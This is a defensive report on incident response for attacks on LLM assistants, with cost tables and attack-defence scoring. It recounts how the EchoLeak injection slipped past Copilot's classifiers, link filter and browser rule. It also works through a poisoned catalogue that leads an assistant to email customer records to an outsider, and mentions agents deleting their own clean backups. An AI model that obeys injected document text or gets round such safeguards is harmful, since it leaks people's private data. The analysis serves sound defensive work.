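EchoLeak, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Researchers at the company Aim Security found it. It received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, partly because the victim did not have to click anything. OWASP's account describes how the attack got past several protections:

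1. The attacker sent an email whose instructions seemed to address its human reader, so Microsoft's classifiers for injected prompts did not catch them.
2. When Copilot processed the email, a link in it captured confidential data from Copilot's context in the link's address.
3. Copilot normally removed such links. The attacker wrote this one in a form of Markdown, a simple formatting language, that the safeguard missed.
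4. A browser rule restricted which sites could receive requests. The attacker got round it through quirks in SharePoint and Teams, two other Microsoft products.

Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, and OWASP reports that no customers were compromised. The classifiers, the link safeguard and the browser rule were part of Microsoft's service, so a customer who learned of the flaw first could not have repaired them, but could have turned Copilot off or reduced the data it could reach. A central repair protects every customer, including those without a security team. However, customers depend on the provider to explain what it changed and whether anyone exploited the flaw.

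EchoLeak shows who has to make such a repair, but not how quickly a provider would act while attackers were stealing data. Fixing these components closes only one route of attack, as did the repair to Salesforce's Agentforce, so customers still have reason to limit what Copilot can read.

### Whom to notify, and when

The law may require an organisation to report an attack while it is still investigating. CoSAI lists several laws that can apply, and the table gives their main deadlines. Which laws apply depends on the organisation, the data and the harm, so legal staff have to decide.

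| Law | Who must report | To whom and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | The organisation that decides how personal data is used, often the deployer | The data protection authority within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely; the people affected without undue delay if the risk is high |
| NIS2 (EU) | Operators of essential and important services | The national authority or response team, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident |
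| DORA (EU) | Financial firms | Their regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it |
| HIPAA (US) | Healthcare organisations and insurers | The patients affected within 60 days, and the health department |

Under the GDPR, a provider that processes personal data on a deployer's behalf must tell the deployer about a breach without undue delay. All fifty US states have breach notification laws. The federal law CIRCIA covers critical infrastructure, but its reporting duty depends on a final rule from the US cybersecurity agency, so operators should check whether that rule is in force.

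The Cloud Security Alliance notes that Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. What this report calls a deployer can be a provider under the Act. For example, a company that builds a recruitment tool on a hosted model and sells it under its own name is the provider of that tool.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments effective from 27 July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date covers uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the second covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The incident-reporting duty in Article 73 probably has little practical effect before those dates, because it applies only to high-risk systems. But it is in a different chapter from the main requirements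 for those systems, so companies should have a lawyer confirm the date. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025.

### How researchers and experts tested the guidance

Much of this guidance rests on expert judgement. OWASP convened a panel of experts to produce its guide, and CoSAI's governing board approved its framework. Four of CoSAI's five case studies concern attacks that researchers demonstrated. The fifth is the Capital One data breach, an attack on the bank's cloud systems that did not involve a language model. The AI Safety Institute illustrates its framework with three invented cases, and in each one the organisation that adopts the framework does better.

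Tuscano and Pagna Disso developed the Practical Incident-Response Framework for Generative AI Systems (GenAI-IRF), which sorts incidents into six recurring types and provides a playbook based on existing standards. They tested it through simulated incidents and reviews by AI-security practitioners from universities, finance and technology companies. They reported close agreement between assessors, a high usability score and faster resolution than with baseline procedures.

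They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the assessors agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.88. If two assessors sorted incidents into six types and used each type equally often, chance agreement would be one in six, and a kappa of 0.88 would mean that they agreed on about 90 per cent of cases. This agreement is useful when several teams share a framework, because a team could start the wrong playbook if they disagree about the type of incident. However, the assessors could still agree on the wrong type.

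The framework scored 86.4 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey with a range of 0 to 100. An average product scores about 68. The survey measures how easy people found the framework to use, not whether its steps would remove every poisoned memory.

The faster resolution is the most relevant result for an organisation choosing a framework, but a simulation may leave out the longest delays. For example, a playbook might cut a team's own work by a third, from 60 minutes to 40. If a real incident also involves three hours of waiting for the provider, the total falls by only about 8 per cent, from 240 minutes to 220. Participants in a simulation know that an incident is under way, while real responders may first spend days dismissing the signs. Prepared scenarios also can't show how well a playbook works against an attacker who changes methods after each response.

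Organisations can measure some of these delays. CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, technical drills that record response times, and exercises that include business, legal and communications staff. An unannounced drill at night, with real calls to on-duty staff and the provider's support line, would show how long the handovers take.

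## Choosing responses by cost, complexity and lifecycle stage

Any of several responses can often stop or slow the same attack, but their costs differ widely. To choose between them, responders need to know what each one costs, how easily it goes wrong and whether anyone has built what it depends on.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) rates the cost of security measures from 1 (very low) to 4 (high). The table uses this scale for the cost of having each response ready. Ratings marked S come from the paper, and those marked J are judgements on the same scale. Complexity (how hard a response is to carry out correctly during an attack) and lifecycle stage are also judgements.

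| Response | Cost | Complexity | Stage to build it | Incident phase | Team | What remains unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a session | 2 J | Low | Design | Containment | Security operations | Shared documents, saved text |
| Limit or block an account | 2 J | Low | Building | Containment | Security operations | Other accounts, instructions in documents |
| Disable a tool | 2 J | Low | Building | Containment | Security operations | The injected text, other tools |
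| Allow only approved tool calls | 1–2 S | Medium | Building | Containment, eradication | Application developers | False content in permitted calls |
| Require human approval | 4 S | Medium | Design | Containment, recovery | The department that owns the task | Actions that tired reviewers wave through |
| Revoke credentials | 2 J | Medium | Deployment | Containment | Security operations | Data already copied |
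| Filter with a text rule | 2–3 S | Medium | Building | Containment | Security operations, application developers | Reworded attacks, stored text |
| Retrain a guard model | 3 J | High | Deployment | Containment, eradication | Machine-learning engineers | Attacks unlike the examples |
| Trace and delete stored items | 3 J | High | Design | Eradication | Application developers, data owners | Items the trace missed, copies elsewhere |
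| Restore a snapshot | 2 J | Medium | Deployment | Eradication, recovery | Application developers | Saved outputs outside the snapshot |
| Edit the system prompt | 1 J | Medium | Building | Containment, eradication | Application developers | The model's susceptibility |
| Roll back or switch the model | 3 J | Medium | Deployment | Containment, eradication | Application developers | Poisoned memories and documents |
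| Fine-tune or retrain the model | 4 J | High | Building | Eradication | Machine-learning engineers | Differently worded attacks |
| Withdraw the service | 3 J | Low to stop, high to restore | Deployment | Containment | Incident commander, application developers | Everything in storage |

A response with a low rating can still be expensive to use. Withdrawing a service takes one command, but the organisation then loses all the work the service did. Nagaraja and Bahsi give human approval a high rating of 4 because a permanent approval step needs permanent staff, but approving a few payments by hand for two days costs little.

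### What developers have to build before an attack

Some capabilities work as soon as developers add them. A switch that disables email, for example, applies from the next tool call. But provenance records and snapshots cover only the period since the application began keeping them. The memory in the earlier example holds 50,000 entries and gains 400 a day. If developers start recording provenance today, the existing entries will still have no known origin, and it will take 125 days before half the memory does. Developers short of time should start with provenance, because they can't recover missing records later.

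Developers also have to protect snapshots from the agent itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) assumes that an attacker will target the means of recovery. It recommends keeping backup accounts out of ordinary agents' reach, preventing agents from making backups expire in bulk, and holding at least one copy offline or under separate administration. Otherwise, an agent allowed to remove old files could delete the only clean copy of its memory.

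Developers can also build the response into the agent. *AIR* (2026) adds runtime checks, containment, recovery and eradication to the loop in which an agent chooses and carries out its actions. This could save the minutes it takes to reach a person. As with filters, these checks are more reliable when ordinary code performs them than when the model does.

### How published catalogues label their measures

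An organisation can look for these ratings in existing catalogues, such as MITRE ATLAS, a widely used public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and measures against them. PromptRiskDB's *Monitoring and Maintenance AI Mitigations* is part of a website whose entries have the same names as ATLAS measures. The site labels each measure with one or more lifecycle stages and a category. For example, it lists the configuration of agents' permissions under "Deployment" and "Technical - Cyber". The category describes the kind of measure, so a reader still has to work out which team would carry it out. The stage can also be vague, since PromptRiskDB assigns the detection of adversarial inputs to five stages.

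AIDEFEND, an open-source catalogue of defences, sorts them by tactic, part of the technology, phase of development and operation, and the threat frameworks each one addresses. Its tactics follow MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of conventional defences, and include isolate, evict and restore, which roughly match containment, eradication and recovery. AIDEFEND does not sort defences by cost or team.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* maps security controls to four lifecycle stages. It lists runtime monitoring under only the last two stages but incident response under all four, which is consistent with the need to prepare a response long before using it.

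CACAO, the playbook format that CoSAI uses, comes closest to labelling responses by cost. Playbooks can include an impact number, which the standard defines as the disruption that the playbook itself causes. CoSAI gives a value of 60 to its sample for detecting poisoned training data, although that playbook only scans data and has a person review the results. CoSAI gives no value to its prompt-injection and memory playbooks, which suspend sessions and can take an agent offline. Organisations that adapt these samples should fill in the number so that responders can compare playbooks quickly.

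### Cost levels and attack-defence trees

Nagaraja and Bahsi base a measure's cost level on engineering effort, new infrastructure, the work of running it, and its effect on users. A level 1 measure takes one engineer and a minor settings change, and users don't notice it. Level 2 adds a small service or software library and perhaps an extra step for some users. Level 3 requires several teams and noticeable changes to how people work. Level 4 is an organisation-wide programme that may also slow the system down.

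To compare what the measures achieve, they modelled a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside tools. They drew an attack-defence tree for each of three attack goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and blocking access to records. Each tree has the goal at the top and the steps towards it below, with each defence attached to the step it makes harder.

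Every step has an exploitability score, which is higher when the step is easier for the attacker. The formula comes from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard for rating software flaws:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

- AV, the attack vector, is how close the attacker must get: 0.85 over the internet, 0.62 from a neighbouring network, 0.55 with local access to the system and 0.20 with physical access.
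- AC, attack complexity, is 0.77 if the attack needs no special conditions and 0.44 if it depends on particular timing or settings.
- PR, privileges required, is 0.85 for an attacker with no account, 0.62 for one with an ordinary account and 0.27 for one who needs administrator rights.
- UI, user interaction, is 0.85 if the attack works without a user's help and 0.62 if a user has to do something, such as click a link.

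Nagaraja and Bahsi took each step's values from a similar published flaw. Malware on a user's computer gets the easiest value for every factor, so it has the highest possible score, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

They then combined the scores. Where an attacker can choose between several steps, the easiest one counts, so the combined score is the maximum. Where the attacker needs all the steps, the hardest one counts, and the score is the minimum. A complete attack path consists of a way in followed by the attack itself:

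E(path) = min(E(way in), E(attack))

### The prompt-injection path and its four hardening scenarios

In the prompt-injection path, the attacker first gains control of what reaches the model and then delivers the malicious prompt. The model has five ways in:

| Way in | Score | Measure and cost level | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a user's account | 2.84 | Multi-factor login (3) and short-lived sessions (2) | 0.71 |
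| Take over a user's computer | 3.89 | Endpoint protection (2) | 2.22 |
| | | Device binding (3) | 1.62 |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 | Permissions limited by role (2) | 1.23 |
| Steal an API key | 2.07 | Keys with narrower permissions (2) | 0.90 |
| Intercept web traffic | 2.22 | Stricter encryption and certificate checks (2) | 1.62 |

The easiest way in and the injection itself both score 3.89, so the path does too. Endpoint protection, which detects and blocks malware on users' computers, makes a takeover more complex and cuts the takeover's score to 2.22. The path's score falls only to 2.84, because an attacker can still hijack an account or be a malicious user.

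Device binding, which ties a session to a registered computer, cuts the takeover score further, to 1.62. The path still scores 2.84, so the extra cost achieves nothing on this measure. Nagaraja and Bahsi nevertheless chose device binding for the first of their four hardening scenarios:

| Scenario | Easiest way in | Injection | Path | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | None |
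| Harden one way in | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 3 |
| Harden all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 2–3 |
| Add guardrails against the injection | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1–3 |
| Harden all ways in and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2–4 |

The guardrails standardise the text of prompts, separate instructions from data with markers or fields, and block attempts to override instructions. They leave every entry point open but reduce the path's score more than device binding does. Adding human approval to the five hardened entry points doesn't lower the score further. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this useful, because an organisation can use the score to spot a redundant control before paying for it. They still see a place for human approval as a last check on dangerous medical actions.

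They also scored attacks on the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks, including memory poisoning. Restricting which tasks it may run, checking their order and verifying stored context lowered the score for this attack path from 3.89 to 1.62. Also closing every entry point did not lower it further.

These scores are a poor guide to indirect injection. The tree gives direct and indirect injection the same five entry points, so multi-factor login and encryption appear to protect against both. But a supplier can hide an instruction in a price list without hijacking an account or intercepting traffic. For a poisoned document, responders should give more weight to guardrails and restrictions on tools.

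The treatment of complexity is also questionable. When no guardrails protect the injection step, Nagaraja and Bahsi give it the complexity shared by most of the five ways in, so its score falls to 2.22 once all five are hardened. But a real attacker would use the easiest way in. Nagaraja and Bahsi also count a tie as high complexity and call this conservative, but this lowers the score and makes the attack look harder.

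Finally, the scores barely distinguish the attacks. The study adds a fixed value for harm, after which 13 of its 15 attack branches score 7.5 out of 10. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge this clustering, but consider the absolute score less important than how far a measure lowers a path's exploitability and what the tree shows about where engineers should focus.

### Why levels and scores can't replace a cost estimate

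The cost levels are ordinal, so they rank measures by cost without showing how much more one level costs than another. Adding them is therefore misleading. For example, if a level 2 measure costs a company $10,000 and a level 4 measure costs $500,000, two level 2 measures cost far less than one level 4 measure, even though their levels add up to 4. Dividing a reduction in exploitability by the cost level has the same problem, although one of the paper's research questions asks for the greatest reduction "per unit cost".

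Detection and response don't affect the exploitability score. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave out alerts, logging, audits and regular key replacement because these don't make a single successful attack any harder. They acknowledge that such measures reduce overall risk by limiting how long an attacker stays and how much damage follows. Two companies could have assistants that both score 3.89 and each lose $5,000 an hour during an attack, but the company that stops the attack in five minutes would lose about $400, while the one that takes five days would lose $600,000.

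### A rule for comparing total costs

Responders can estimate these differences in money:

total cost = labour + lost service + (harm per hour × hours until effective) + harm remaining

Labour is the staff time needed to carry out the response. Lost service is the value of the work that users can't do while the response is in force. The term in brackets is the damage done before the response takes effect. Harm remaining is the damage from anything that gets past the response until developers finish a lasting repair. Responders can leave out harm done before they choose a response and any later work that every option requires, since these don't affect the comparison.

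In this invented example, an assistant is emailing 600 customer records an hour to an outsider, and the company puts the harm at about $8 a record, or roughly $5,000 an hour. A lasting repair will take 24 hours. The assistant is worth $2,000 an hour to the company, of which email accounts for $400. A filter would block harmless work worth $50 an hour. Responders can shut the assistant down in 15 minutes, disable email in 30, or put a tested filter in place in two hours.

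| Response | Labour | Lost service | Harm until effective | Harm remaining | Total | Total if harm is 12 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the assistant | $500 | $48,000 | $1,250 | $0 | $49,750 | $63,500 |
| Disable email | $500 | $9,600 | $2,500 | $3,000 | $15,600 | $76,100 |
| Add a filter | $2,000 | $1,200 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $33,200 | $363,200 |

Disabling email is the cheapest of the three responses, at $5,000 an hour. If both harm terms are twelve times larger, perhaps because the records contain medical details, shutdown becomes the cheapest.

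Responders can also calculate where the choice changes. If the hourly harm is *k* times that in the first case, disabling email costs $10,100 + $5,500*k* and shutdown costs $48,500 + $1,250*k*. Shutdown therefore costs less than disabling email only when *k* is above about 9, or $45,000 an hour. The filter costs $3,200 + $30,000*k*, which is less than disabling email only when the harm is below about $1,400 an hour. Responders in this case need to know only whether the harm is below about $1,400 an hour, above about $45,000 or somewhere in between.

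A combination may cost less than any single response. Suppose responders disable email and add the filter, which catches data that leaves through links and so cuts the remaining harm from $3,000 to $700. At $5,000 an hour, the total is $16,500, slightly more than disabling email alone. With twelve times the harm, the total is $51,700, less than the $63,500 for shutdown.

The rule works badly for harm that people can't sensibly price, such as a danger to patients. In that case, responders should first rule out every option that leaves the danger in place, then use the rule to compare the rest. Responders also shouldn't delay an easily reversed measure to improve the estimate, because at $5,000 an hour, a 20-minute discussion costs almost $1,700.

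### Choosing by recovery time instead

Some researchers choose response actions by how quickly the system will recover. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on logs from 68,000 incidents, paired with suitable responses. During an incident, their tool looks up current information about the flaws named in the logs. The model then proposes several actions and predicts the outcome of each, and the tool selects the one with the shortest expected recovery time. Recovery took up to 22 per cent less time than with plans from leading general-purpose models.

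*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a later version that withholds an action if it conflicts with the system's constraints or with the predicted results. It then gets outside feedback, for example by trying the action on a simulated copy of the system. The method cut recovery times by up to 30 per cent in tests on four public datasets. In both studies the language model advises the responders and isn't the system under attack, so the percentages don't show how much time such planning would save after a prompt injection.

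The response with the fastest recovery isn't always the cheapest. Suppose that shutting down the assistant lets developers repair it in 18 hours instead of 24. At $5,000 an hour of harm, shutdown would still cost $37,750 ($500 + $36,000 + $1,250), more than twice the $15,600 for disabling email. At $60,000 an hour, shutdown would be both faster and cheaper, costing $51,500 compared with $76,100 for disabling email.

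Planning by recovery time has the advantage of covering a whole sequence of actions. The cost rule compares options at one moment, so responders have to apply it again as the situation changes. Once they have disabled email, for instance, the harm per hour is much lower, and they have time for a slower and more careful cleanup.

### A poisoned document that sends email

Suppose the 600 records an hour are leaving because of a hidden instruction in a supplier's catalogue on the company's shared drive. The assistant retrieves the catalogue, follows the instruction and emails customer records to an outside address. It has also saved some memories and support tickets based on the catalogue. A combined response could go as follows:

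1. Security operations disable sending and freeze the queue of unsent messages. Users can still search, read and draft.
2. They copy the logs, memory, retrieval store and configuration.
3. They block the catalogue by its identifier and pause imports from the shared drive. Then they reset every session that retrieved it.
4. Developers trace the memories and saved outputs from those sessions and quarantine them. Meanwhile, legal and communications staff arrange to notify the affected customers.
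5. Developers add a temporary filter for the instruction's wording, in case the drive holds other copies.
6. Data owners review the quarantined items. Developers delete the harmful ones, rebuild the affected part of the index and clear the cached answers.
7. Developers add code that refuses any recipient the user hasn't approved. They replay the attack and variants of it on a copy of the system.
8. The assistant returns to sending email, at first only with the user's approval for each message.

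Disabling sending comes first because it stops this leak wherever the instruction is hidden. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the same reason for starting with credentials, outgoing connections and automatic forwarding when responders haven't located the compromise. Freezing the queue, which the agent-security survey *SoK* (2026) also recommends, keeps messages written before sending is disabled from going out afterwards.

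If another office keeps its own copy of the index, developers must clean or disconnect that copy before step 6, or synchronisation may restore the catalogue. After step 7, they should keep the attack as a regression test, as *SoK* advises, and run it whenever they change the model or the prompt.

#### Without a switch for the email tool

If the application has no switch for disabling email, developers have to change its code. Suppose this takes four hours and $2,000 of labour. Disabling email then costs 2,000 + 9,600 + 20,000 + 3,000 = $34,600, slightly more than the $33,200 for a filter. Full shutdown also becomes the cheapest option once harm reaches about $8,500 an hour, instead of $45,000.

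Responders should first check whether they can revoke the assistant's email credential. If revoking it takes half an hour, and 200 users later spend five minutes each reconnecting at $30 an hour, the total cost is about $16,100, only $500 more than using a switch.

If revocation isn't possible either, the switch would have saved $17,600 compared with the filter, the next cheapest response. Building the switch for $8,000 would then be worthwhile if the company thought such an attack more than about 45 per cent likely during the switch's life.

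#### Without provenance records

Missing provenance records change the choice at step 4. Keeping email off during the cleanup costs $400 an hour, and staff time costs $100 an hour. Suppose tracing and deleting the poisoned memories takes three hours with good records and leaves a 5 per cent chance of a repeat attack costing $15,600. The expected cost is $300 for staff time, $1,200 for the email outage and $780 for the risk of a repeat attack, or $2,280 in total.

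Without provenance records, responders can search the memory for the attacker's wording. If the search takes 12 hours and leaves a 30 per cent chance of a repeat, it costs $1,200 + $4,800 + $4,680 = $10,680. Restoring a clean snapshot takes two hours but loses 4,000 legitimate memories. If each memory is worth a dollar, the total is $200 + $800 + $4,000 = $5,000. Restoring the snapshot is therefore the best choice unless there are provenance records, in which case selective deletion is best.

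Restoring the memory doesn't correct the support tickets. If the assistant has written 2,000 tickets since the catalogue arrived and nobody knows which ones the catalogue influenced, checking them all at five minutes each would take about 167 hours. With provenance records, staff would check only the tickets from sessions in which the assistant read the catalogue or a memory based on it.
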